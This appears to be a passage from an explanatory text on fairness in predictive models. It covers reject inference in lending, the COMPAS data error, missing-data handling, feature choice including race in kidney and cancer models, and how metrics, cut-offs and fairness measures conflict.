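Kozodoi and colleagues could compare the usual remedies because the lender Monedo had approved a random sample of applicants, including bad risks. They trained models using ten methods and tested them on that sample. The table shows five of these methods. The last column gives the average share of bad loans if the lender approves the safest 20 to 40 per cent of applicants.

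| Treatment of refused applicants | What speaks for it | AUC | Bad loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | It is simple and invents no outcomes | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Count them all as bad | It trusts the earlier decisions | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Give more weight to approved applicants who resemble them | It uses only real outcomes | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Assign outcomes at assumed rates for each band of scores | It can allow for refused people being riskier | 0.804 | 24.0% |
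| Estimate outcomes for a selected few | It limits the number of wrong guesses | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Counting every refused applicant as bad did worst of the ten methods. Monedo had approved only 20 to 40 per cent of applicants, so many of those it refused would have repaid. This method also records everyone refused because of prejudice as having failed to repay. Most of the other differences between methods are small, and the best-performing method is the researchers' own, tested on one lender's data.

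Evaluation matters more here than training. The researchers' estimate of a model's AUC was typically off by 0.12 when they tested it only on approved applicants. The error fell to 0.01 when they also simulated outcomes for refused applicants, using existing scores as the odds. In a separate experiment with artificial data, testing on approved applicants gave an estimate that about 1 per cent of loans would go bad, but the actual figure was 21 per cent. Fairness checks that compare groups only among accepted people have the same weakness, and *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) treats this as the naive approach.

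A random sample like Monedo's is the best evidence, but few lenders have one. Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues (2019) note in *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* that such a sample is very costly, because the lender must lend to people it would normally refuse. Whether to pay for it is also a value judgment, because the lender loses money and some borrowers end up with debt they can't repay, while people whom the old rules wrongly excluded get a chance to show that they can repay.

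A court can hardly release defendants by lottery, but it may have a partial substitute if it assigns cases to judges more or less at random. Some judges release more people than others, and the lenient judges' records show what happens to defendants whom stricter judges would have detained. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025), in *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, used New York bail judges this way and got more accurate predictions. The method can't supply outcomes for defendants whom every judge detains.

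Another option is to ask experts what would have happened. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for cardiac arrest patients, where treatment decisions can leave it unknown whether someone would have recovered. It evaluates the model separately on cases with certain outcomes and those with only expert guesses. This is sensible, because a combined score would not show how much it depends on opinion.

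### Rules that remove people

Exclusion criteria usually have a reason. A lender might drop business loans, for example, because the model will score only households. Some rules drop information instead of people, to make the model fairer. Mitchell and colleagues mention a bail tool whose designers set a time limit after which a missed court date no longer counts against a defendant.

You can catch many bad rules by asking whether a rule would have treated the same person differently if their outcome had been different. If so, it distorts the rate the model is supposed to learn.

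The best-known failure of this check is in a dataset on COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published records of people whom Broward County, Florida, had screened with COMPAS in 2013 and 2014. It had tracked their arrests through March 2016, using re-arrest as a proxy for reoffending. The data became a standard test dataset in fairness research.

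For its two-year file, ProPublica kept everyone it had observed for two years, plus anyone who had reoffended within two years. Two people might both have been screened in October 2014, about eighteen months before the records end. If one was re-arrested after six months and the other never was, the rule keeps only the first. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, noticed the problem when he plotted the screening dates. All 998 people in the file who were screened after 1 April 2014 had reoffended.

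He removed those 998 and recalculated the published figures.

| | ProPublica's file | Corrected file |
|---|---|---|
| People | 7,214 | 6,216 |
| Reoffended within two years | 45.1% | 36.2% |
| Labelled high-risk but did not reoffend, as a share of all labelled high-risk | 39% | 48% |
| Labelled low-risk but reoffended, as a share of all labelled low-risk | 31% | 24% |
| False positive rate (share of non-reoffenders labelled high-risk) | 32.3% | 32.3% |
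| False negative rate (share of reoffenders labelled low-risk) | 37.4% | 37.3% |

The false positive rate could not change, because it is calculated only from people who did not reoffend, and the correction removed none of them. The false negative rate barely changed because the 998 had scores similar to those of the other reoffenders.

ProPublica's main finding therefore stands. In both files, COMPAS labelled as high-risk 44.8 per cent of Black defendants and 23.5 per cent of White defendants who did not reoffend. The figures that Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, had used in its defence did change. Among defendants labelled high-risk, the share who reoffended was 55 per cent rather than 63 for Black defendants, and 49 per cent rather than 59 for White defendants. Northpointe had analysed the same file without spotting the error.

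ProPublica's rule was a mistake rather than a value judgment, since nobody would defend it, but repairing it involves a choice. Barenstein dropped everyone screened too late, which is simple but discards real cases. He also ran a survival analysis, which can keep people with short records by counting each only for the time they were observed.

### Incomplete records

Suppose a lender has records on 8,000 people in group A and 2,000 in group B. Income is missing for 5 per cent of A and 20 per cent of B, which is 400 people in each group. The lender can delete those records, fill in the missing values or use the fact that income is missing as a predictor.

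Deleting the records with no stated income is the quickest option and requires no invented values. It leaves 7,600 people in A and 1,600 in B, and B's share of the data falls from 20 to 17.4 per cent. The 400 people removed from B may also differ from those who stay, for instance because they do casual work and have no payslip. The lender must still decide how to handle future applicants who state no income. If it turns away incomplete applications, it refuses 20 per cent of B and 5 per cent of A before the model scores anyone.

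Filling in missing values keeps everyone in the data. The most common method uses the average of the recorded values. If recorded incomes average $40,000 in A and $25,000 in B, the overall average is about $37,400, because most records come from A. Each of the 400 people in B with a missing income then gets one $12,400 above their group's average, which makes the gap between the groups look smaller than it is. Using each group's own average avoids this, but it uses a sensitive attribute to prepare the data and assumes that people who leave the question blank earn as much as those in their group who answer.

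Treating the blank as information means adding a category such as "not stated" and letting the model learn how that category relates to the outcome. This keeps every applicant in the data without inventing incomes. It works well when a blank has a definite meaning, as in one census dataset where occupation is missing for children. But the model may penalize applicants for the blank itself, and blanks are four times as common in B. The meaning of a blank can also change when the lender redesigns its form.

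### Automatic cleaning and its effect on groups

Many systems clean their data automatically each time they retrain. In *Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making*, Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues (2024) tested how this affects groups defined by sex, race and age. They trained and evaluated 26,400 models of three types on five public datasets: two from the US census, two on credit and one on heart disease.

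They tried three kinds of repair. For missing values, they filled in the column's mean, median or most frequent value, or a "dummy" category that marks the value as missing. For outliers, they replaced extreme numbers with typical ones. One of their rules for finding outliers takes the range that holds the middle half of the values and flags any value that falls outside it by more than 1.5 times its width. If the middle half of applicants earn between $25,000 and $45,000, the rule flags everyone listed as earning more than $75,000, including people who do earn that much. For labels, they used software to find records whose outcomes looked wrong, then flipped those outcomes.

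They measured fairness in two ways. The precision gap is the difference between groups in the share of selected people who deserve to be selected, and the recall gap is the difference in the share of deserving people the model selects. The baseline for missing-value repairs was a model trained after deleting the incomplete records, and the baseline for the other repairs was a model trained on the unrepaired data.

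| Repair | Accuracy worse / better | Precision gap worse / better | Recall gap worse / better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing values (108 configurations) | 13% / 44% | 22% / 31% | 37% / 15% |
| Outliers (189) | 48% / 22% | 24% / 15% | 49% / 4% |
| Labels (21) | 24% / 62% | 48% / 33% | 5% / 81% |

Across both measures, cleaning significantly worsened fairness in 212 of 636 comparisons, improved it in 108, and made no significant difference in the rest. These are shares of one study's configurations, many of which use the same data, so they don't give the odds for a new project. Nobody knows the true values in these datasets, so some of the repairs may have introduced errors. The study covers conventional cleaning, so its figures don't apply to a language model that repairs records.

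The results for missing values complicate the case against deleting incomplete records. Missing values were more common in the disadvantaged group in four of six comparisons, so deleting those records usually shrinks that group's share of the data. Yet filling in the values was more likely to widen the recall gap than to narrow it. But when Guha and colleagues compared people by two attributes at once, such as white men with Black women, filling in values narrowed the precision gap in 52 per cent of configurations and widened it in 6 per cent.

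No single cleaning method is safe everywhere, but a team that looks for one that doesn't worsen fairness will probably find it. The researchers examined 40 combinations of dataset, sensitive attribute, type of error and fairness measure. In 37 of them, at least one method did not worsen fairness, and in 17 at least one improved both fairness and accuracy. For categories, the dummy value improved fairness 27 times and the alternative 22 times. Teams seldom look for a method that preserves fairness because they usually choose the one that gives the highest accuracy.

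## Deciding which features the model may use

Once a team knows whose records it will use, it has to decide which columns to use as features. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that including every column can make a model worse at predicting the construct. This contradicts the usual advice, which is to include everything because training gives useful features more weight and useless ones little or none. There are also five reasons to leave out a feature even if it would improve the predictions.

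| Ground for exclusion | Example | What the team has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| It is unlawful | Race in an American loan model | What to do about lawful features with a similar effect |
| It will not be known in time (leakage) | Calls from debt collectors, when scoring new applicants | When to make the decision |
| People can game it | Whether a defendant thinks a hungry person has a right to steal | How much false answers matter, and who loses by answering honestly |
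| It invades privacy | Whether a defendant used hard drugs as a juvenile | Whether a better prediction justifies asking |
| People should not be judged on it | Whether a defendant's parents were ever arrested | What a person is responsible for |

The last three examples are questions from the COMPAS questionnaire. Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues used them in a survey on which features people consider fair (*Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, 2018).

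Legislators have already made some of these judgments, but the law leaves others open. *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022) describes a tension between the two main American discrimination doctrines. Disparate treatment concerns decisions that treat people differently because of their group, and disparate impact concerns neutral-looking rules that put one group at a disadvantage. A lender that uses sex to correct a gap between men and women may avoid disparate impact but create disparate treatment.

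Features that are hard to game can be ones people aren't responsible for. A defendant who guesses the purpose of the question about the hungry person will say no, whatever he believes. Nobody can change whether their parents were arrested, so that answer is harder to game, but it is also much harder to defend as a reason for keeping someone in jail. The best features are those people can change only by changing the outcome too. Paying bills on time, for example, improves a credit score and also makes the person a better risk.

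### Leakage and the date of the decision

Leakage happens when the training data contain information that the decision-maker will not have when using the model. Suppose a lender has records of 1,000 past loans, 50 of which went unpaid. Its debt collectors called 48 of those 50 borrowers and 20 of the other 950. A model that flags everyone who got a call seems to work well, because it finds 48 of the 50 unpaid loans. But new applicants have not had these calls yet, so the model will not flag any of them. Testing on held-out loans does not reveal the problem, because those records contain the calls too.

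A column with a harmless name can also leak. If staff update a borrower's income whenever the borrower asks for more time to pay, the "income" column partly records who had trouble paying. The remedy is to rebuild each record as it stood on the day of the decision. Some AutoML tools flag suspiciously predictive features, but someone still has to specify the decision date.

Removing leakage is mostly technical work, since nobody would defend using information from the future. But choosing the prediction date is a value judgment, and it determines which features count as leakage. If the lender wants to decide which existing borrowers to help, rather than which applicants to accept, the model can legitimately use calls from debt collectors. A college that predicts dropout at enrolment has only school grades and family background to go on. If it waits until the end of the first term, it can judge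 students on their own work at college, but some will already have left.

### Leaving out sensitive attributes

Fairness through unawareness means leaving sensitive attributes such as race or sex out of the model's features. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, says that few researchers favour it, because machine learning can effectively recreate a missing attribute from the others. For example, a zip code can stand in for race, as can a combination of features that seem harmless on their own. Researchers often call such a feature a proxy for race, using "proxy" in a different sense than in "proxy for a construct".

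Combining many weak clues can produce an accurate guess. Suppose two groups are the same size, and 60 per cent of one group but only 40 per cent of the other like a certain kind of music. Guessing a person's group from this alone is right 60 per cent of the time. With 25 clues of the same strength, unrelated to one another within each group, following the majority of the clues is right about 85 per cent of the time, and with 101 clues, about 98 per cent.

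A model will use these clues if group membership helps to predict the target, even though it is not trained to guess anyone's group. The care-programme tool, for example, was biased against Black patients although race was not among its features.

Removing every feature associated with race is rarely practical, since income and savings would have to go too. Tschantz warns that association can be measured in so many ways that an auditor could call almost any feature a proxy for race. He distinguishes between whether a feature could stand in for race and whether the model actually uses it that way. The second is more useful to check, but both checks require data on race. A team that leaves race out of the model should therefore usually still keep it in a separate file, or nobody can compare results between groups.

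### Race in the kidney equation

Doctors judge how well kidneys work by their filtration rate. Measuring it directly is slow and expensive, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. For about two decades, the standard American equations also used race. The 2009 version multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients. A Black patient whose estimate would otherwise have been 18 got 20.9. This mattered because patients not yet on dialysis generally start building up waiting time for a transplant only at 20 or below.

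The adjustment for race had some basis in data. *GFR Equations* (Merchant, Gadegbeku and colleagues, 2023) cites a study in which Black patients had 8.7 per cent more creatinine than other patients, even after the researchers allowed for body size and other factors. The cause is unclear. In 2021 a task force of two American kidney organisations recommended equations that do not use race.

The developers tested the new equation on 4,050 people whose filtration rate had been measured directly, 579 of them Black. The table gives the median errors, in millilitres per minute for a standard body size.

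| Equation | Black patients | Other patients | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 equation with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 3.2 |
| 2009 equation with the race multiplier deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 7.6 |
| 2021 equation, fitted again without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 7.6 |

Fitting the equation again without the multiplier produces half as much error for Black patients as just deleting the multiplier, but it increases the error for everyone else. Both changes more than double the gap in error between the groups, so neither makes the equation statistically more even-handed. For Black patients, the median error of the 2021 equation is about as large as that of the 2009 equation, but in the opposite direction.

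Whether that is an improvement depends on which error does more harm. An estimate that is too high can delay a diagnosis or a transplant. An estimate that is too low leads to earlier referral, but Merchant and colleagues point out that it can also exclude Black patients from clinical trials, kidney donation and some cancer drugs. In one study they cite, 18 per cent of Black patients would have received different advice on cancer drugs depending on which equation was used. Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, also objects on behalf of other patients, citing a projection that 5.51 million non-Black adults would lose a diagnosis of kidney disease.

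A better measurement would remove much of this dispute. Equations that combine creatinine with a second blood marker, cystatin C, are more accurate and have smaller gaps between groups without using race. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, a systematic review, notes that two research teams that disagreed about removing race from creatinine equations both considered cystatin C promising. The obstacles are its cost and availability.

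The American transplant network, OPTN, also tried to restore waiting time that patients had lost because of the old equation. Under OPTN's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate*, in force since January 2023, hospitals must search old records for evidence that Black candidates could have qualified sooner. According to OPTN (2025), a candidate is eligible if a past estimate was above 20 but would have been 20 or less without the race adjustment.

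A study of 181,314 transplant candidates, which HealthDay summarised in 2026, found that 21,119 had received extra waiting time. The median gain was 1.7 years, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026). Black patients' transplant rate rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings just after the policy began, then levelled off, while the rate for other patients did not change significantly. The study compares periods before and after the policy, so other changes may have contributed to the rise. It is evidence about compensating patients for past estimates, not about which equation is more accurate.

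Fewer than one in three Black candidates received any credit, partly because of missing records. At the hospital studied in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, 104 of the 274 eligible Black patients lacked the necessary laboratory results, and 109 received credit.

### Race in cancer predictions

Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, tested what happens when a model omits race. They used the records of 4,230 patients in Southern California who had surgery for bowel cancer between 2008 and 2013. The models predicted whether the cancer would return within three years, so that doctors could monitor high-risk patients more closely.

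One model left out race and ethnicity. A second included them and let their effect vary with the stage of the cancer. Two other models were more elaborate, and one of them was fitted separately for each group. Both did slightly worse overall, probably because some groups were small. The table compares the first two models when doctors closely monitor everyone with a predicted risk above 5 per cent. Net benefit weighs the recurrences caught against unnecessary monitoring, and is given as a percentage of the best possible result.

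| Group | Cancer returned | Recurrences missed, without / with race | False alarms, without / with race | Net benefit, without / with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 9.5% | 3.1% / 7.9% | 69.1% / 64.1% | 62.7 / 60.4 |
| Black | 13.8% | 8.3% / 7.0% | 65.0% / 74.9% | 72.5 / 70.9 |
| Hispanic | 13.0% | 12.0% / 9.2% | 70.0% / 75.7% | 65.2 / 66.2 |
| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 12.5% | 10.0% / 1.6% | 64.4% / 81.9% | 65.7 / 67.5 |

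Including race in the model shifts monitoring from White patients to the other groups. The model then catches more recurrences among minority patients, but it also gives them more false alarms and misses more recurrences among White patients. Khor and colleagues conclude that simply omitting race may lead to worse care for minority patients.

Their results for Black patients only partly support that conclusion. Without race, the model's predictions were too high for low-risk Black patients and too low for high-risk ones, and including race largely corrected this. Including race also reduced missed recurrences from 8.3 to 7.0 per cent, but only about 76 Black patients had a recurrence, so the difference is roughly one person. The model without race had a higher net benefit for Black patients and a higher AUC (0.79 against 0.76). For Hispanic patients, monitoring everybody had a higher net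 benefit than using either model.

The evidence for including race is stronger for breast cancer. *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model* reports the results of removing race and ethnicity from a model that helps to decide how often to screen women. Without them, the model predicted only 61 per cent of the number of advanced cancers that occurred among Black women. Among Black women who developed advanced cancer, the share it had classed as at intermediate or high risk fell from 75.3 to 47.5 per cent. Among Asian women, that share rose from 6.1 to 16.7 per cent, but the model now overestimated their risk.

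Including race can also improve a model's predictions when another feature is less reliable for one group. If family histories are less complete for Black patients, "no family history" is weaker evidence that they are at low risk, and a model that includes race can account for this. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* makes this argument using data on bowel cancer.

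In these models, race is not a cause of disease but a stand-in for factors that nobody measured or recorded well, so the first step is to try measuring those factors. Where that is impossible, leaving race out can harm the people the omission was meant to protect. But any argument based on accuracy depends on how well the target captures the real outcome. Khor and colleagues, for example, identified recurrences partly from patterns of medical treatment, and acknowledge that errors in this method could affect their findings on bias.

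### When a feature improves the wrong prediction

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues set out when a biased target turns a useful feature into a harmful one. Let *Y* be the construct, *Y*′ the proxy used as the target, *Z* the feature in question and *X* the other features. In the simplest case, *Z* adds a fixed amount per unit to the prediction. Leaving it out then gives a smaller average squared error for the construct if

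sign of E[Cov(*Y*, *Z* | *X*)] = − sign of E[Cov(*Y*′, *Z* | *X*)].

Here Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together, and E is an average over everyone. The condition holds if, among people alike on the other features, those with more of *Z* tend to have more of the proxy but less of the construct, or the reverse. Training on the proxy then pushes the prediction in the wrong direction for the construct.

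Their more general formula compares the errors with and without *Z*. If *Ŷ* is the prediction that uses *Z*, including *Z* changes the average squared error for the construct by

E[Var(*Y*′ | *X*)] − E[Var(*Y*′ | *X*, *Z*)] − 2E[Cov(*Ŷ*, *Y* | *X*)].

The first two terms give the improvement in predicting the proxy, which here counts against the feature. The last term offsets this if the prediction also moves with the construct. A feature can therefore do harm even when the two signs agree. In the simplest case, this happens if training on the proxy gives *Z* more than twice the weight the construct would justify.

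Arrests show how the signs can differ. Suppose people in each of two neighbourhoods commit an average of four offences a year. Police make an arrest for half of the offences in the first neighbourhood and a quarter in the second. Dana lives in the first and Eli in the second, and each was arrested twice last year. That suggests about four offences for Dana and eight for Eli. Because eight is well above average, Eli's arrests may partly reflect bad luck, and a better estimate for him is six (assuming that individual rates follow an exponential distribution).

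| | Dana, heavily policed | Eli, lightly policed |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests last year | 2 | 2 |
| Expected offences next year | 4 | 6 |
| Expected arrests next year | 2 | 1.5 |

A model that uses neighbourhood to predict arrests ranks Dana above Eli. That ranking is correct for arrests but backwards for crime. A model without neighbourhood gives them the same score, which is also wrong for crime, but less so.

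In a 2023 preprint, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues give equations for a similar case, in which arrests depend on behaviour, policing and chance. When neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, leaving it out of the model makes predictions of arrests worse but predictions of behaviour better.

The researchers also used 25,918 felony arrests from a large American county. One model predicted re-arrest from age and past arrests, and the other also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. Nobody knew who had actually reoffended, so the researchers simulated it under different assumptions. The simpler model was better at predicting crime if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and record. If they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend, the model with location was better. Whether courts should ignore location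 therefore depends on how it relates to actual reoffending, which arrest records cannot reveal.

In the medical example, which does not need simulated outcomes, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used a synthetic version of the care-programme data to train two models to predict spending. One used 150 features, and the other used 128, leaving out past spending and demographic details. At every programme size tested, the smaller model found more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and selected more Black patients. A team that has to use a biased target can therefore sometimes reduce the harm by choosing features carefully. If the proxy differs from the construct only by random noise, however, the usual advice to include every available feature still holds.

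### What people consider fair

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues surveyed 576 Americans about ten kinds of information that COMPAS uses. Respondents rated how fair it was to use each one in deciding whether to release a defendant on bail. The table shows the results for the 196 respondents recruited through an online work platform. The other 380, chosen to resemble the US population, ranked the features similarly but disagreed more among themselves.

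| Information about the defendant | Fair | Unfair |
|---|---|---|
| Current charges | 95% | 3% |
| Own criminal history | 94% | 3% |
| Substance abuse | 68% | 24% |
| Stability of job and housing | 62% | 29% |
| Personality | 46% | 44% |
| Attitudes to crime | 40% | 51% |
| Neighbourhood safety | 30% | 64% |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 26% | 67% |
| Social life and free time | 23% | 70% |
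| Education and behaviour at school | 21% | 71% |

Most respondents rejected five of the ten features, although none of the ten is a sensitive attribute such as race or sex. When people in a pilot survey gave reasons, they mentioned relevance in 74 per cent of responses, far more often than discrimination. A check for sensitive attributes alone would therefore miss most of their objections.

The respondents also rated each feature on eight properties, including relevance, reliability, privacy and whether a person can control it. A simple model could use these ratings to predict, with about 88 per cent accuracy, whether someone would call a feature fair. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues infer that people mostly share moral reasoning but disagree about the facts, especially what causes what. That is encouraging, because evidence can settle some factual disputes. But people may also first decide that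 a feature is unfair and then rate it as irrelevant.

Other surveys suggest that judgments of fairness also vary with political views. *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) cites research in which very liberal respondents found the use of features in bail decisions less fair than very conservative ones did. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of the field, reports that people considered race and political affiliation less fair to use than age and health. Surveys like these are most useful for finding features that a team will have to defend. They cannot settle what is fair, and the general public is not the group that COMPAS is used to score.

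### Questions to ask about each feature

A team can save work by asking about the score last, because a feature that fails either of the first two questions below needs no further discussion. A higher score doesn't settle any of the earlier questions.

1. Will the decision-maker have this value on the day of the decision, in the form in which it appears in the training data?
2. Does the law allow its use for this decision, in this place?
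3. Can people change it without changing the outcome? If so, the model may reward those who know how it works.
4. Would people reasonably object to the organisation collecting it or using it for this purpose?
5. Would the decision-maker be willing to give it to the person affected as a reason? "You missed four payments" is easier to defend than "you live in the wrong street".
6. What might it be standing in for, and can the team measure that directly? For race in the kidney equation, a second blood marker did much of the work.
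7. Does it affect how the target gets recorded, as policing affects arrests? If so, the team should write down whether it expects the feature to have the same relationship with the construct, and why.
8. How do the results change for each group when the team trains the model with and without it? The team should make this comparison on the best available measure of the construct as well as on the target.

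## Choosing the metric, the cut-off and the final model

Software can train hundreds of candidate models on the same target, records and features. Someone then has to rank them, set the cut-off and put one into use. Many researchers rank by accuracy, which counts a missed cancer and an unnecessary operation as one error each. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. At two of the conferences, more than half of the papers used accuracy.

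### What accuracy, AUC and calibration measure

Accuracy depends only on which side of the cut-off each prediction falls, and AUC only on the order in which the model ranks people. Calibration is how closely the predicted probabilities match what happens. If a model is well calibrated, about 30 in 100 of the people it gives a 30 per cent risk will have the outcome.

Suppose a lender tests three models on 1,000 past loans, 100 of which went unpaid. Each model sorts the loans into a riskier and a safer group. Model C's probabilities are model B's divided by ten.

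| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskier group | 50 loans at 80% | 300 loans at 30% | 300 loans at 3% |
| Unpaid loans in it | 40 | 90 | 90 |
| Safer group | 950 loans at 6.3% | 700 loans at 1.4% | 700 loans at 0.14% |
| Unpaid loans in it | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| Accuracy at a cut-off of 50% | 93% | 90% | 90% |
| AUC | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Calibrated? | Yes | Yes | No |

Model A has the highest accuracy, while B and C tie for the highest AUC. If an unpaid loan costs the lender as much as a lost customer, A is better, with 70 errors against 100. If an unpaid loan costs nine times as much, B is better, because refusing its riskier group costs 300 units (210 lost customers and 10 unpaid loans), while refusing A's costs 550.

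B and C have the same AUC, but a lender that refuses anyone with a risk above 10 per cent would refuse 300 people with B and nobody with C. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, make the same point about a model for ovarian tumours. Dividing its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but doctors who relied on the new probabilities would advise even women at extremely high risk of cancer against extensive surgery. Calibration isn't enough either, because a model that gave all 1,000 borrowers a 10 per cent risk would be calibrated on average but wouldn't help the lender choose between them.

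Flores and colleagues show that several common metrics are averages of the harm done by errors, taken over different assumptions about how bad each kind of error is. Accuracy uses only one assumption, that both kinds are equally bad. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), gives equal weight to every possible balance between the two. AUC weights these balances according to the model's scores, so how much a missed cancer counts depends on the model.

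Critics of the Brier score object that it averages over cut-offs no doctor would consider. Flores and colleagues agree, and propose averaging only over a plausible range, such as 5 to 20 per cent. This suits a team that can't agree on one cut-off but can agree on limits.

Van Calster and colleagues are less critical of AUC. They consider it a good measure of how well a model separates people with and without the outcome, and say it was never meant to reflect misclassification costs. But they also say no AUC value is high enough to show that a model is useful, which counts against rules such as the minimum of 0.7 set by an interviewee in Guerdan and colleagues' study. They recommend reporting AUC together with a calibration plot, the spread of predicted probabilities and a measure that includes misclassification costs. Both papers imply that a team shouldn't choose its final model by AUC alone.

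### Setting the cut-off from the costs of errors

The lender's rule for refusing a loan also works in medicine. If *p* is the probability that a patient has a disease, *C*_FN the cost of a miss (a false negative) and *C*_FP the cost of a false alarm (a false positive), the doctor should act when

*p* × *C*_FN > (1 − *p*) × *C*_FP,

which is the same as *p* > *t*, where

*t* = *C*_FP / (*C*_FP + *C*_FN).

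A cut-off of 0.5 assumes that a miss is as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is nine times as bad, the cut-off should be 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1.

Suppose a clinic has 10,000 patients. A calibrated model gives 100 of them a risk of 0.7, 600 a risk of 0.2 and 9,300 a risk of 0.02.

| | Cut-off 0.5 | Cut-off 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 100 | 700 |
| Expected false alarms | 30 | 510 |
| Expected misses | 306 | 186 |
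| Expected cost (false alarm = 1, miss = 9) | 2,784 | 2,184 |
| Accuracy | 96.6% | 93.0% |

The difference comes entirely from the 600 patients with a risk of 0.2. Flagging them causes 480 false alarms but prevents 120 misses. With each miss counted as nine false alarms, those misses equal 1,080 false alarms, so flagging is better by 600. Accuracy falls because it counts all errors equally, and flagging adds 480 while preventing 120. If a miss were only three times as bad as a false alarm, the 120 misses would equal 360 false alarms, and the clinic should not flag these patients.

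Doctors disagree about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. In the tumour example, they often choose extensive surgery at a cut-off of 10 per cent, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each woman who has cancer. When Van Calster and colleagues consulted clinicians from different countries, the acceptable cut-offs ranged from 5 to 40 per cent. At 5 per cent a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and at 40 per cent it is one and a half times as bad. For criminal justice, *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates that missing a reoffender is from 2.6 to more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm. By the formula, these estimates imply cut-offs from 28 per cent down to about 6 per cent. A defendant facing jail might well consider a false alarm much worse than these estimates imply.

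Some teams choose the cut-off that maximizes a statistic, such as the sum of sensitivity (the share of ill people flagged) and specificity (the share of healthy people not flagged). Van Calster and colleagues reject this because it treats the two shares as equally important, which is almost never true in medicine.

The formula works only if the probabilities are calibrated and the clinic has room for everyone above the cut-off. If the clinic has a fixed number of places, as the nursing programme did, it has to rank people instead. In that case, Flores and colleagues recommend comparing models by how many of the people selected have the outcome. The formula also treats each decision separately, but Mitchell and colleagues point out that refusing one family member a loan can affect whether another can repay theirs.

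### Why fairness measures conflict

A single cut-off is appealing because people with the same score get the same decision. If the scores are calibrated in every group and a given error does the same harm to anyone, the same cut-off also minimizes the expected harm from errors in every group. But even then, error rates can differ widely between groups.

The COMPAS dispute arose from this. ProPublica pointed to the gap in false positive rates between Black and White defendants, while Northpointe pointed out that similar shares of the defendants labelled high-risk in each group went on to reoffend. Chouldechova shows that an imperfect tool can't satisfy both sides if the groups reoffend at different rates.

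Let *r* be the share of a group that reoffends. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people labelled high-risk who reoffend, and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. In a group of *N* people, *rN* reoffend, and the tool labels *rN*(1 − FNR) of them high-risk. For each of these correct labels there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong labels by the (1 − *r*)*N* people who do not reoffend gives Chouldechova's identity:

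FPR = *r* / (1 − *r*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different values of *r*, their false positive rates have to differ. The table gives an invented example.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend | 500 | 250 |
| Labelled high-risk | 500 | 250 |
| Reoffend, among those labelled high-risk (PPV) | 400 (80%) | 200 (80%) |
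| Labelled low-risk, among those who reoffend (FNR) | 100 (20%) | 50 (20%) |
| Labelled high-risk, among those who do not reoffend (FPR) | 100 (20%) | 50 (6.7%) |

A court could raise group B's false positive rate to 20 per cent by labelling another 100 people who would not reoffend as high-risk, but the PPV in group B would fall to 57 per cent. It could instead lower group A's false positive rate to 6.7 per cent and keep the PPV at 80 per cent, but the tool would miss 73 per cent of group A's reoffenders. In ProPublica's data, 51 per cent of Black and 39 per cent of White defendants reoffended. The screening-date error that Barenstein found inflates these figures, but the conflict arises whenever the groups' reoffending rates differ.

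Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking whose point of view each measure reflects. A defendant who will not reoffend cares about the false positive rate, the chance of being wrongly labelled. The PPV matters more to a judge, who knows the label but not whether the defendant will reoffend. Both concerns are reasonable, so choosing between the measures is a value judgment.

The harm a false positive does depends on how the label is used. If a high-risk label adds a year to a sentence, the average extra time for people who do not reoffend is the false positive rate times one year. The COMPAS false positive rates were 44.8 per cent for Black defendants and 23.5 per cent for White defendants, so Black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve about two and a half months longer on average than their White counterparts. The first version of Chouldechova (2016) found that the gap in false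 positive rates persisted among people charged with minor offences who had short criminal records. If the label instead brings help, such as drug treatment, a false positive does less harm, and it may matter more whether the tool misses people in one group at a higher rate.

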